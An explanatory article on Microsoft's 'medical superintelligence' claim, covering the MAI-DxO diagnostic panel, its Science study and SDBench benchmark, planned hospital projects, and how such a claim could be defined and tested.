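# Microsoft's "Medical Superintelligence": The Claim, the Boston Hospital Study and the Mayo Clinic Model

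## What Microsoft announced in October 2026

"Medical superintelligence" is Microsoft's name for its goal of building artificial intelligence that exceeds human ability in medicine. People disagree about how far it would have to exceed that ability, and at which tasks. The company has used the phrase since 2025, and it came back into the news on 22 October 2026, when the journal *Science* published a study by Microsoft researchers of a diagnostic system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). The same day, the company's AI division, Microsoft AI, published *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), a post on what reaching the goal would take.

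In the study, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 hard simulated cases drawn from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), compared with 36 percent for general physicians who had textbooks and online references, according to International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, called the result a step toward medical superintelligence. Microsoft also said that it plans to study the system with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, and Suleyman said the company is building a separate healthcare model with Mayo Clinic, the large nonprofit hospital system based in Minnesota. The scores come entirely from the simulation, and no results have been reported yet from either hospital project.

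### Diagnosis, language models and benchmarks

A diagnosis identifies the disease or condition that explains what is wrong with a patient. Doctors seldom reach one in a single step. They use the symptoms and the patient's history to draw up a differential diagnosis, which is a list of the conditions that could be responsible. They consider both likelihood and danger when ordering the list, and may want to rule out an improbable condition early because missing it could kill the patient. After each further question, examination or test, they remove a condition from the list or move it up or down.

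King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, describe a patient who comes in with a cough and a fever. The doctor looks at blood tests and a chest X-ray before feeling confident that it is pneumonia. At the start, the possible diagnoses might also have included influenza and bronchitis, and a clear X-ray would have made pneumonia less likely. King and Nori call this process sequential diagnosis. Part of the skill is knowing when to stop testing, since every test costs money and takes time, and some hurt.

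A language model is a program that produces text. Developers train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that directs an existing language model through set roles and steps. The roles are those of several doctors who work up a case together. Microsoft tried it with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian report that includes remarks Microsoft executives made to the technology news site TechCrunch. The headline score therefore depended on another company's model, and the contribution of Microsoft's own software has to be assessed separately.

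A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, used to score different systems or people in the same way. The early benchmarks for medical AI were questions from the licensing exam that doctors must pass to practise in the United States. Within about three years, language models had come close to perfect scores on them. King and Nori took this as a reason to distrust the questions, arguing that multiple-choice items reward memory and make AI systems look more competent than they are. An exam question also supplies the relevant findings, whereas a doctor has to gather them. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King, who leads the health unit at Microsoft AI, told Reuters in an interview that ran in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

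Microsoft responded by building its own benchmark, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench). It withholds the details of a case until the system or the physician asks for them, and it assigns a notional price to each test. This resembles a consultation more closely than an exam question does, but a score on it is direct evidence only about cases presented in this form.

### One finished study and two unfinished projects

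The simulation study is complete. Besides the NEJM cases, the researchers ran MAI-DxO on 325 more ordinary emergency department cases from a hospital database, and it again scored well above the physicians. Nobody treated or interviewed a patient in either test. Spider's Web's *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (2026), a Polish report with a headline about the AI crushing the doctors, also relays the researchers' caveats. The tests used written case descriptions in a controlled setting, and the system did not have to read medical images, cope with patients who leave things out, or follow anyone's health over time. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the comparison was with individual physicians, not teams of specialists. This matters because hospitals usually send cases as hard as the NEJM ones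 to such teams.

Microsoft plans to run a prospective study at Beth Israel Deaconess, meaning one that researchers design in advance and that collects data as patients come in. Patients would interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers would compare its assessments with those that doctors reach independently. EconoTimes noted that Microsoft gave no start date. Reuters described the study as a test of triage, or deciding which patients need care soonest, in emergency waiting rooms. King described a broader study to TechCrunch, with more than one kind of setting, and said that he and his colleagues believe it will be the largest of its type. He also said that the technology is ready for evaluation in real conditions, which is a much smaller claim than readiness for use and a reasonable one to make based on a simulation.

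Olsen (2026) reported in *Mayo's latest AI bet* on 4 June that Mayo Clinic and Microsoft were developing a frontier model (one at the leading edge of what AI can do). The companies said it should support earlier and more accurate diagnosis and help with planning treatment. Unlike MAI-DxO, which sends instructions to existing models, this project involves training a new one. According to Mayo Clinic's announcement, the model will first be used in Mayo's own clinical environment, where staff can keep testing and refining it. Suleyman told TechCrunch in October that it should be released in 2027.

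Microsoft has announced a study of MAI-DxO with patients in Boston, while the partners at Mayo have announced that they will build another system and use it in-house. Calling both of these "trials" therefore conflates two different things. Engineers can learn a good deal from in-house testing about where a product fails, but such testing does not by itself show whether patients do better with the product than without it. That requires a comparison, which researchers must choose before they see the results.

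### From the health team to the *Science* paper

Suleyman and King, who are behind the project, worked together at DeepMind before joining Microsoft. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. A year later DeepMind acquired King's start-up Hark, which made an app for managing clinical tasks, and the two men then launched DeepMind Health. Suleyman moved to Microsoft in March 2024 to run its new consumer AI unit (Fortune, 2025), and King followed within months.

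At the end of 2024 Microsoft AI launched a health team of clinicians, designers, engineers and AI scientists, some of whom it had hired from DeepMind. The team focused first on the public rather than hospitals. King and Nori called it a consumer effort and said people were already bringing health questions to Microsoft products such as Bing and Copilot in more than 50 million sessions a day.

Microsoft made MAI-DxO public on 30 June 2025, when it released a preprint (a paper shared before outside experts have reviewed it) and the post by King and Harsha Nori, who now heads AI within the health unit. Eric Horvitz, then Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a medical graduate, co-wrote the preprint. MAI-DxO's best configuration, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 85.5 percent of the same 304 NEJM cases, while 21 practising physicians averaged 20 percent.

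That gap drew a lot of attention, but the result had an obvious weakness because the physicians had worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools. King and Nori defended this as a fair comparison with raw human performance, but conceded that the system still needed testing on everyday illness. The *Science* study partly addressed both points by giving some physicians reference materials and adding the emergency department cases, though the physicians still worked without colleagues.

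On 6 November 2025 Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team. According to Fortune, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had until then barred the company from pursuing artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work) on its own and had capped the size of the models it could train. Under that cap, Microsoft could orchestrate other companies' large models, but it would probably have struggled to train a frontier medical model like the one it is now developing with Mayo. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, the Microsoft AI post that introduced the team, Suleyman distanced it from any open-ended race and wrote of AI "within limits" that solves concrete problems, including medical diagnosis.

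By mid-March 2026 Microsoft had announced Copilot Health, its consumer health service. An episode of the podcast AI Unraveled, *The Architectural Roadmap to Medical Superintelligence*, was about the service. The Mayo Clinic announcement followed in June, and Microsoft expects the Mayo model to improve Copilot Health eventually.

The *Science* paper appeared in October, nearly sixteen months after the preprint. By then Google and OpenAI had also published results to support the claim that their systems match or beat doctors. Google had gone further in one respect by testing its conversational system, AMIE, with real patients while doctors supervised. It published that clinical study, carried out with Beth Israel Deaconess, in *The Lancet* the same month.

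### What Suleyman said, and when he said it

The most quoted sentence, Suleyman's statement to *Wired* that Microsoft had taken "a genuine step toward medical superintelligence", predates October 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’* dates the *Wired* report to 30 June 2025, the day the preprint came out. According to OODA Loop's summary, *Microsoft unveils AI diagnosis tool in effort to transform medicine*, Suleyman also told the *Financial Times* that the result was a step toward medical superintelligence, which could ease staff shortages and long waits for care.

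Suleyman's October 2026 statement is less well documented. Сизов writes that Suleyman called the *Science* result a step toward "medical superintelligence", but quotes only those two words and doesn't mention where he used them. The substance matches what Suleyman had said sixteen months earlier. However, the word "genuine" comes from his 2025 sentence in *Wired*, which endorsed the results of a different experiment, with an older model and physicians who had no books, and not those of the *Science* paper.

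Suleyman mostly made predictions when he spoke to TechCrunch in October. He expects that in 2027 AI in medicine will be on the verge of the kind of breakthrough it has already had in programming. His example was a model that forecasts how a patient's medical record will develop, which he thinks clinicians would value highly. He also expects healthcare models to become ten times as capable over the next 24 to 36 months, but he did not say how that would be measured.

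Suleyman had made an earlier forecast in November 2025. Dastin's *Microsoft's Superintelligence Team to Target Medical Diagnosis* reports him saying that in diagnosis Microsoft had a "line of sight to medical superintelligence" within two to three years, or between late 2027 and late 2028, though he allowed that getting there would still require breakthroughs. His blog post of the same month, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft to develop healthcare AI ‘superintelligence’*, is less specific, saying "in the next few years". In 2025 he was predicting when AI would reach a goal in diagnosis, and in October 2026 how fast healthcare models in general would improve. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the date has slipped because the October window runs about a year later, from late 2028 to late 2029.

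Suleyman expects such speed because of what he calls a flywheel, in which a company puts a model into use, sees where it falls short, corrects it, and repeats the process. He says this is how chatbots and then programming tools improved, and he thinks it will begin next year for medical records and for software that supports clinical decisions. The argument has some force, and it helps explain why Microsoft wants a model in use at Mayo. But a programmer can usually run a piece of code and find out within minutes whether it works, while a wrong diagnosis may take months to discover, and may never be discovered if the patient recovers anyway or goes to another hospital. Medical models would therefore probably improve more slowly, unless Microsoft and its partners find a way to learn what happened to the patients.

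## What "medical superintelligence" could mean

In November 2025 Suleyman predicted that medical superintelligence in diagnosis could be two to three years away. Checking that forecast requires knowing what would count as medical superintelligence, and Microsoft has made that unnecessarily hard to determine. The company used the phrase in the title of a June 2025 post without explaining it, then described it loosely that November. In October 2026 it gave a one-sentence definition that sets a much higher bar than either earlier use.

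### Microsoft's own definitions

King and Nori did not define "medical superintelligence", but they compared AI with physicians on breadth and depth of expertise. A family doctor handles a wide range of conditions in patients of every age, while a rheumatologist knows far more about joints and autoimmune disease but isn't the right doctor for a heart murmur. They wrote that no single physician could cover everything in the NEJM cases, whereas an AI system doesn't have to choose between breadth and depth and so can outperform any individual physician on many aspects of clinical reasoning.

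That is plausible, since doctors have limited time to train. But the comparison is with one doctor, and an AI with more medical knowledge than any individual might still have less than a hospital's specialists combined. King and Nori also expected AI to complement doctors, whose work includes dealing with ambiguity and earning families' trust. It is unclear from this whether they were aiming for a system that is better than doctors at medicine as a whole or only at part of it.

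Suleyman came closer to a definition in his November 2025 post for Microsoft AI. He wrote that medical superintelligence would bring "expert level performance at the full range of diagnostics" and capable planning and prediction in working clinics. He said it would make world-class clinical knowledge and treatment available everywhere.

"Expert level" is an odd phrase here because the same post describes superintelligence as going far beyond human performance. The breadth-and-depth argument could reconcile the two. No doctor is an expert across the full range of diagnostics, so a system that matched cardiologists on hearts and neurologists on brains would exceed every individual doctor in breadth, even if it never beat a specialist in the specialist's own field. Suleyman may have meant this, but he didn't say so explicitly.

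Suleyman was also careless about the human baseline when he wrote that doctors "max out" at about 20 percent on the NEJM cases. King and Nori had reported 20 percent as the average for their 21 physicians. Someone who read only Suleyman's post would think Microsoft had shown that it could beat the best doctor, which is a much stronger claim than beating the average one.

The October 2026 definition comes from the post that Microsoft AI published alongside the *Science* paper. As Сизов relays it, medical superintelligence is the ability to outperform today's strongest human-led health systems in medical reasoning and coordination, at every stage of care. The comparison is now with a whole health system, including its specialists, laboratories and case conferences, and it covers treatment and follow-up as well as diagnosis. Microsoft also hopes to move beyond testing on single tasks and to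 work with clinicians and health systems to improve results.

Even this definition doesn't settle which health systems are the strongest, on what measure, or by how much the AI has to beat them. Many doctors now use AI, so it is unclear whether a "human-led" system can include it. It is also unclear whether the AI has to outperform these systems alone or can work alongside clinicians. If the comparison is fixed to the hospitals of 2026, an AI could qualify and still perform worse than the hospitals of 2030, which will have better AI of their own.

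### Humanist superintelligence

The medical goal is part of a wider programme. Suleyman leads the MAI Superintelligence Team, and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reports that Microsoft AI's chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, and other senior researchers were to shift their focus to the same work. The team's stated aim is "humanist superintelligence", which Suleyman defines as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He pictures systems that work mostly in one field and have little autonomy. In a shorter version on the company's website, he describes AI that stays controllable and amplifies what people can do without replacing them.

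Both versions are mainly about whom the AI serves and who controls it. Neither gives a threshold of ability for deciding when a medical system counts as superintelligent.

Suleyman's post names personal companions, medicine and clean energy as three fields for this kind of AI. Medicine was the only one for which he could cite a result from Microsoft itself. He prefers separate fields for safety reasons. He wrote that nobody he had met in industry or policy had a reassuring answer to how to control a system that keeps getting smarter than people. He thinks a series of superintelligences that each stick to one field should pose less severe problems.

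Software that only suggests diagnoses has fewer ways to do damage than software with unrestricted access to the internet. However, GPT-5 and the other models behind MAI-DxO are general-purpose and can also write code or draft a contract. Only the job Microsoft gives them is narrow. A medical superintelligence built this way would have whatever risks the underlying model has, and the surrounding software and the people running it would have to impose the limits.

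### Neighbouring terms

General superintelligence would exceed people at nearly everything, while medical superintelligence would only have to exceed them at medicine. A general superintelligence would presumably also be better than people at diagnosis, at least at the reasoning involved. Microsoft could therefore reach its medical goal partly because another company had built a better general model.

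Narrow tools such as image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, are at the other extreme. A classifier might detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more reliably than any radiologist but be unable to recommend what to do about the patient's fever. It would be superhuman at one step of the work, and all of Microsoft's descriptions are more ambitious than that.

"Expert-level" AI would match a competent specialist, and it may matter more to patients than AI that surpasses the best ones. King told TechCrunch, as Сизов reports, that the biggest problem in health care is the growing gap between demand for medical expertise and its supply. A town without a neurologist would gain far more from a competent one than Boston would from one slightly better than its best. Suleyman's promise of world-class knowledge everywhere is about access, which AI could provide without surpassing human experts.

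Reis-Filho and Chang use a similar-sounding term, "biomedical superintelligence", for a system that generates new biomedical knowledge. They point out that analysis cannot supply the result of an experiment that hasn't been done. An AI that recognised every known disease without fail but discovered nothing would not meet their standard, though it might well meet Microsoft's.

### Four readings and the evidence each would need

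At its weakest, calling an AI medically superintelligent could mean that it does better than an average generalist at one task. A stronger meaning is that it diagnoses better than the best specialist in each field, and a still stronger one is that it does better than teams of specialists across diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. The strongest is that patients end up healthier because of it.

Beating the average generalist is fairly easy to test. Researchers give the AI and a group of ordinary doctors the same cases, let the doctors use whatever they would use at work, and compare the scores. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, covers eight studies along these lines, and the AI did better on the main measures in all eight. In one of them, Tu and colleagues had 20 primary care physicians and a Google model hold text consultations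 with actors who played patients. The model's first choice of diagnosis was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the physicians, though the physicians weren't used to consulting by text. If medical superintelligence meant only beating the average generalist, AI would have reached it some time ago, and roughly half of all generalists would qualify too, since roughly half are better than average.

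To show that an AI diagnoses better than the best specialists, researchers would have to recruit leading cardiologists, neurologists and so on, and test each on cases from their own field. They would have to report each field separately, because the AI could score well overall and still do badly in one field. They would also have to choose the "best" specialists before the test, because whoever comes top of a group of twenty on a handful of cases is partly lucky and may not come top again.

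Script concordance tests, one of the formats that the *Nature Medicine* supplement covers, present a case, add new information, and ask how far it should shift the diagnosis or the plan. Examiners score the answers by how closely they match those of an expert panel. This is a sensible way to test whether an AI reasons as experts do, but it can't show that the AI reasons better, since the AI would lose marks wherever it was right and the panel wrong. Evidence of superhuman diagnosis needs an answer that doesn't depend on expert opinion, such as a biopsy, surgical findings, or the later course of the illness.

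The claim about teams comes closest to Microsoft's October definition. To support it, researchers would have to compare the AI with specialists working as they actually do. In cancer care, for example, a surgeon, an oncologist, a radiologist and a pathologist may discuss a patient and agree on a plan. The comparison would have to run for weeks or months, because much of the skill lies in changing the plan when a treatment fails or a new symptom appears. Liévin and colleagues ran a simulated version, also covered in the supplement, using 100 scenarios with several visits each and, again, actors as patients. A Google model produced an appropriate plan for the first visit 95 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for 21 primary care physicians. The study shows that researchers can test how an AI manages a disease over time, but the supplement lists no study that compared an AI with a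 specialist team.

The hardest claim to establish is that the AI improves patients' health. Researchers would normally need a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients or clinics get the AI, and would compare deaths, complications, delays and unnecessary treatments between the two groups. Unlike the other claims, this one describes the care patients receive, which depends on more than the AI's intelligence. Simple text messages reminding people to take their pills could improve their health, and a brilliant diagnostic system might not if doctors ignored its advice or the diseases it found had no treatment. Good outcomes are the best reason to use a system, but to justify the word "superintelligence" Microsoft would also need evidence that the AI had reasoned better than people.

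### Three awkward cases

An AI could beat every doctor at diagnosing rare diseases but miss common ones. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether the system behind the 2025 result was identifying rare diseases without recognising common ones. In an invented example, one patient in a hundred has a rare disease, which the AI identifies 90 percent of the time and doctors 20 percent. For the other 99 patients, the AI is right 70 percent of the time and doctors 90 percent. The AI would look superhuman on a test made up only of rare diseases, but in the clinic it would diagnose about 70 patients in a hundred correctly, compared with about 89 for doctors. It would fail even the weakest reading of "medical superintelligence" if the task were everyday diagnosis, though a hospital might still find it useful for patients whose doctors were stuck.

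A second system names the disease correctly but cannot examine the patient. In a written test, the AI starts from a doctor's examination findings, such as a rigid abdomen. Researchers at Flinders University in Australia raised this limitation in a commentary in *Science*. Aged Care Insite's *Researchers urge caution as diagnostic AI outpaces regulation* reports that they consider physical examination, visual and auditory cues, social context and accountability for the outcome central to safe care, and don't think AI can yet handle these independently. Newer models do accept images, sound and video. In another study in the *Nature Medicine* supplement, which also involved no physical examination, Saab and colleagues gave a Google model skin photographs and heart tracings as well as text, and it still did better than the 19 physicians.

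Being unable to examine patients shouldn't disqualify a system from diagnostic superintelligence. Specialists who advise a colleague by telephone rely on that colleague to examine the patient, and this doesn't count against their reasoning. But any claim about the whole of care has to include the people who examine patients, operate on them and take responsibility for the result, as well as the AI. Microsoft's October definition avoids this problem by covering "reasoning and coordination", which leaves out much of what doctors and nurses do.

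The last case is an AI that beats doctors working alone but not doctors who use AI. If doctors using AI did better than the AI alone, they would still be contributing something, and it would be odd to call the AI superior to human medicine as people now practise it. Three of the eight studies in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* included doctors with AI help: two by Goh and colleagues, with OpenAI's GPT-4, and one by McDuff and colleagues, with a Google model.

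| Study | What it measured | Doctors | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning, six written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Choosing what to do next, five written cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Correct disease among ten suggestions, 302 NEJM cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

Doctors with AI did not outperform the AI alone in any of the three studies. The 2024 result is the most striking, because access to GPT-4 raised the doctors' score by only two points, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than they did with its help. Either they didn't ask it the right questions or they didn't accept its answers. In the 2025 study by Goh and colleagues, doctors with AI performed practically the same as the AI alone. This evidence is limited, because two of the studies used only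 a handful of tidy written cases and all three used models that are now old. Doctors may also learn to work with AI better than these ones did. Anyone who claims superintelligence will have to repeat the comparison with each new model, because doctors will be able to use that model too.

### How to test for it

The *Nature Medicine* comment is the most direct attempt so far to turn the phrase into something researchers can measure. According to GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026), the comment calls current benchmarks inadequate for judging medical superintelligence. It recommends that, before hospitals deploy the systems, they undergo standardised tests based on clinical tasks that reflect the complexity of real practice.

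Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues made a similar complaint in the journal *NEJM AI*, arguing that current benchmarks can't measure clinical ability. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* reports their reasons. The tests don't adequately capture cases that call for nuanced decisions, and they can't evaluate different types of clinical task. They also draw on physicians' knowledge but leave out that of nurses and other staff. Few researchers had tested whether language models could write prescriptions or talk with patients, which is the work people want from them. By comparison, British medical students must pass an assessment of clinical and professional skills as well as a multiple-choice paper before they can join the medical register.

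A task-based test measures how well an AI does a given job. Several of the nine benchmarks in the comment's supplement work this way. In PhysicianBench, for instance, the AI has to complete 100 long tasks inside a simulated records system, looking up a patient's history, placing orders and writing notes. Each task takes 27 actions on average, and examiners check the work at 670 points in all. A test like this is probably a better guide than a diagnostic puzzle to whether a hospital could use the AI.

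Safety should be tested separately, because a model can know a lot of medicine and still give dangerous advice. NOHARM checked the advice of 31 language models for possible harm, using 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The supplement reports potentially severe harm in up to 22.2 percent of cases, and safety scores correlated only moderately with scores on existing AI and medical benchmarks. An average over many tasks is therefore not enough. A sensible standard would also set a maximum rate of serious harm that high scores on other tasks could not offset.

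Consistency matters too. *LLMs Alone Won't Bring Us Medical Superintelligence* (Mullie, 2026) argues that language models can solve a problem once and then fail on an essentially identical one, and that they don't reliably learn from experience. Mullie is chief AI researcher at Doximity, which sells its own AI products to the medical world, and so has an interest in the view that language models alone aren't enough. Still, researchers can easily check for this inconsistency by giving the AI the same case several times, with the details slightly reworded, and counting how often its answer changes.

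Testers also have to know which task they are judging. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for personalised health information. OpenAI hadn't designed it for triage, but it attempted triage anyway, and in an independent evaluation it underrated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies, according to Aged Care Insite. The Flinders researchers concluded that without a clearly defined task and a human comparison, nobody can tell whether such a system improves care or endangers it. The choice of tasks also largely determines whether a system would be judged medically superintelligent. MAI-DxO would have an advantage in a test that consisted mostly of diagnosis, but not in one that consisted mostly of talking to frightened families.

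### Ambition or marketing

Microsoft usually uses the phrase for a goal, as in "path to" or "toward" medical superintelligence, and it isn't dishonest to name a goal one hasn't reached. The ambitious name may also do some good. Microsoft's system had beaten generalists at puzzles in 2025, but the October definition commits the company to the whole course of care and gives critics a standard to hold it to. Superintelligence in one field is also easier to test than general superintelligence, and probably easier to control.

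A claim to be moving "toward" medical superintelligence can hardly be false, because any improvement in medical AI is a step in that direction, however far off the goal is. Readers may also take "superintelligence" to mean a mind far beyond ours, as it does in the wider debate about AI, while the conditions of the test tend to be left out. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare* says Microsoft reports that its AI "has begun to" diagnose more accurately than doctors, in a sentence that doesn't specify which doctors or which cases.

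Microsoft also has a commercial motive. It already supplies clinicians with dictation and radiology tools and regards MAI-DxO as an extension of that business, Сизов reports, and Suleyman told TechCrunch that the focus on medicine could set the company apart from other leading AI laboratories. This motive doesn't make the goal insincere, and Suleyman worked on medical AI long before he joined Microsoft, but it does help explain why the company chose so grand a phrase more than a year before defining it. The phrase is a fair name for the goal Microsoft described in October, as long as nobody takes it to describe MAI-DxO. Microsoft could easily answer most of the objection by naming the health systems it intends to beat, the measures it will use, and a date for publishing the comparison.

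## How MAI-DxO works and what the Science study found

MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors with different jobs, who debate a patient's case until they settle on the next step. Microsoft's preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), described the design. The *Science* paper has the same title and the same fifteen authors, including Suleyman and King, but reports a larger study with newer models.

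### One round of the panel

The panel starts each round with what it has learned about the patient so far, which in the first round is a summary of two or three sentences. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely conditions, with a probability for each. After every finding, it updates the list in a Bayesian manner, raising the probability of conditions that make the finding more likely than their rivals do and lowering the probability of those that make it less likely.

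Dr. Test-Chooser proposes up to three tests per round, picking those that best separate the conditions on the list. A blood test that would be abnormal for all three conditions would not help, even if most doctors would order it routinely. Dr. Challenger plays devil's advocate, looking for anchoring (clinging to a first impression) and for findings that contradict the favoured diagnosis. It can also propose a test that might disprove that diagnosis.

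Dr. Stewardship tries to keep costs down. It argues for a cheaper test when that test would be just as informative, and it can veto an expensive test that is unlikely to reveal much. Dr. Checklist works in the background, checking that the panel's reasoning is consistent and that the tests have valid names, which matters because the benchmark rejects vague orders.

After the debate, the panel must choose one of three actions: asking the patient questions, ordering tests, or committing to a diagnosis. It commits only if its certainty is above a set threshold, and it gets one attempt. Otherwise, Dr. Hypothesis revises the list using the new answers or test results, and another round begins. Microsoft can also switch on a budget tracker, which estimates what the panel has spent and what each proposed test would add, so that the panel can cancel an order based on its price.

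A hospital case conference is useful partly because the participants trained in different fields. But MAI-DxO's five roles all use the same model, so if the model has never learned about a disease, none of them will suggest it. The panel is better suited to correcting errors of method, such as overlooking a finding that doesn't fit.

### The scurvy case

字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Science* paper, retells an example the researchers chose. The patient had fallen repeatedly for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5, working without the panel, focused on nerve disease, including trouble with the autonomic nerves, which control blood pressure and other automatic functions. It ordered one test after another, then gave an explanation that combined several causes and missed the right one.

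MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with the patient's history. The patient rarely ate fruit and had had a gastric bypass, an operation that shrinks the stomach and reroutes the gut so that the body takes in less food and absorbs fewer nutrients. Together these suggest scurvy, a severe lack of vitamin C. The body needs the vitamin to make collagen, a protein that strengthens gums, skin and blood vessels, which is why people with scurvy bruise and bleed. The panel ordered a blood plasma test for vitamin C, and the result confirmed the diagnosis.

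A calculation with invented numbers shows how Bayesian updating can overturn a first impression. Suppose that, based only on the falls and weak legs, Dr. Hypothesis gives a nerve disorder a probability of 50 percent, an autonomic disorder 40 percent and scurvy 10 percent. Then the panel receives another finding, the bleeding gums. If 80 percent of patients with scurvy have them, compared with 5 percent of patients with either of the other conditions, multiplying each probability by the matching rate gives 0.08 for scurvy, 0.025 for the nerve disorder and 0.02 for the autonomic disorder. The total is 0.125, so the probability of scurvy is now 0.08 divided by 0.125, or 64 percent. Scurvy has become the most likely diagnosis, and a vitamin C test is the obvious next test to order.

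Diagnostic programs have used this principle since the 1960s, and Horvitz, a co-author of the paper, was building them in the 1980s. Experts had to supply the probabilities linking each finding to each disease, and Nori and colleagues say this work kept the programs from being widely used. A language model can estimate the probabilities from its training text, which makes the method practical. But the estimates may be wrong, and nobody has checked them one by one as the experts did.

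In another example from the preprint, the panel saved money by asking a question. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated by drinking hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, focused on a toxic reaction to antibiotics. It ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and gave the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel considered in the first round that the patient might have been exposed to a toxin in the hospital, and it asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a targeted test supported this account, and the estimated cost was $795.

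Both are showcase examples. Researchers who reviewed a number of cases found that GPT-5 and o3 sometimes stuck to a first impression when working alone, but the panel's average advantage is much smaller than these two patients suggest.

### How SDBench runs a case

*SDBench*, the benchmark's public website (Nori, Daswani and colleagues), describes a loop between a diagnostic agent, a gatekeeper and a judge. The agent is whatever system a researcher wants to test. The gatekeeper and the judge are language models; the gatekeeper runs the case and the judge marks the answer. In the 2025 study, doctors took the agent's place by typing into a chat window, so they started with the same information as the AI and could take the same three actions.

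The NEJM cases come from the journal's *Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital*, a long-running series of teaching cases. Microsoft used 304 consecutive cases published between 2017 and 2025, ranging from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn whose low blood sugar came from a tumour. Each case runs to several pages in print, but the agent starts with only a few lines. One opening summary describes a 29-year-old woman admitted with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and notes that antimicrobial drugs haven't helped.

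The gatekeeper has the whole case file, including the final diagnosis, and follows rules that physicians devised. It releases a finding only if the agent asks for it and a real doctor could have obtained it that way. It won't interpret a result or offer an opinion, and it holds back images until the agent orders them. The agent has to name a specific test, such as a complete blood count, rather than ask for "blood work". If a single finding would settle the diagnosis, the agent has to order the exact test that reveals it.

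Doctors and AI systems often ask for tests that the real patient never had. In early trials, the gatekeeper replied that such results weren't available, which hinted to the agent that the original doctors had taken a different approach. The gatekeeper now invents a plausible result that fits the rest of the case, without disclosing that it is invented. This removes the hint, but it also means that some of the evidence comes from a model with access to the correct diagnosis.

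Microsoft therefore asked physicians to check whether 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, both real and invented, gave away the diagnosis. They flagged eight but, after discussing them, decided that none had. The doctors in the 2025 study made about fourteen requests per case, so if replies were flagged at the same rate, roughly one case in five would contain at least one flagged reply.

When the agent commits to a diagnosis, the judge compares it with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. An answer gets a 4 if it identifies the core disease but misses or slightly misstates a detail, as long as treatment would be largely the same. An answer in the right general category with a serious error about the cause or the site gets a 3, which counts as wrong. The scale also allows for differences in wording. One doctor might write "bacterial endocarditis" and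 another might name the bacterium infecting the heart, and both would treat the patient the same way.

The judge in the 2025 study ran on o3, which also powered the best version of MAI-DxO, so its marking needed a human check. Microsoft's in-house physicians graded 56 of the system's answers and 56 of the doctors'. They disagreed with the judge on five of the 112, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.70 for the system's answers and 0.87 for the doctors'. The marking looks sound on this evidence, though a check by physicians from outside the company would have been more convincing.

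SDBench also adds up the cost of each case. A doctor's visit costs $300, no matter how many questions the agent asks in a row. Ordering a test ends the visit, so asking more questions afterward adds another $300. A language model translates each test order into standard American billing codes, and SDBench looks up the prices in a 2023 table from a large US health system. SDBench found codes for more than 98 percent of tests, and a language model estimated the prices of the rest.

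The bill leaves out the patient's travel, machine maintenance and the time doctors spend writing reports. Prices also vary widely between hospitals and insurers. The totals are good enough to compare agents, because the same prices apply to all of them, but not to predict what a hospital would save.

### The design of the 2026 study

The *Science* study added 325 emergency department cases to the 304 from the NEJM. The new cases come from *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), a research database of about 425,000 emergency department stays between 2011 and 2019 at the Boston hospital where Microsoft now plans to study patients. The SDBench website describes these cases as closer in form to discharge summaries, the notes that a hospital writes when a patient leaves. The patients were therefore probably ill enough to be admitted, and the set may contain few common minor complaints,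 such as sprains and sore throats.

The doctors in the comparison were mainly general practitioners and general internists, according to 字母榜, and each worked alone. No specialists took part. On the NEJM cases, the researchers measured how doctors did with and without references, which were textbooks and internet searches according to 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report.

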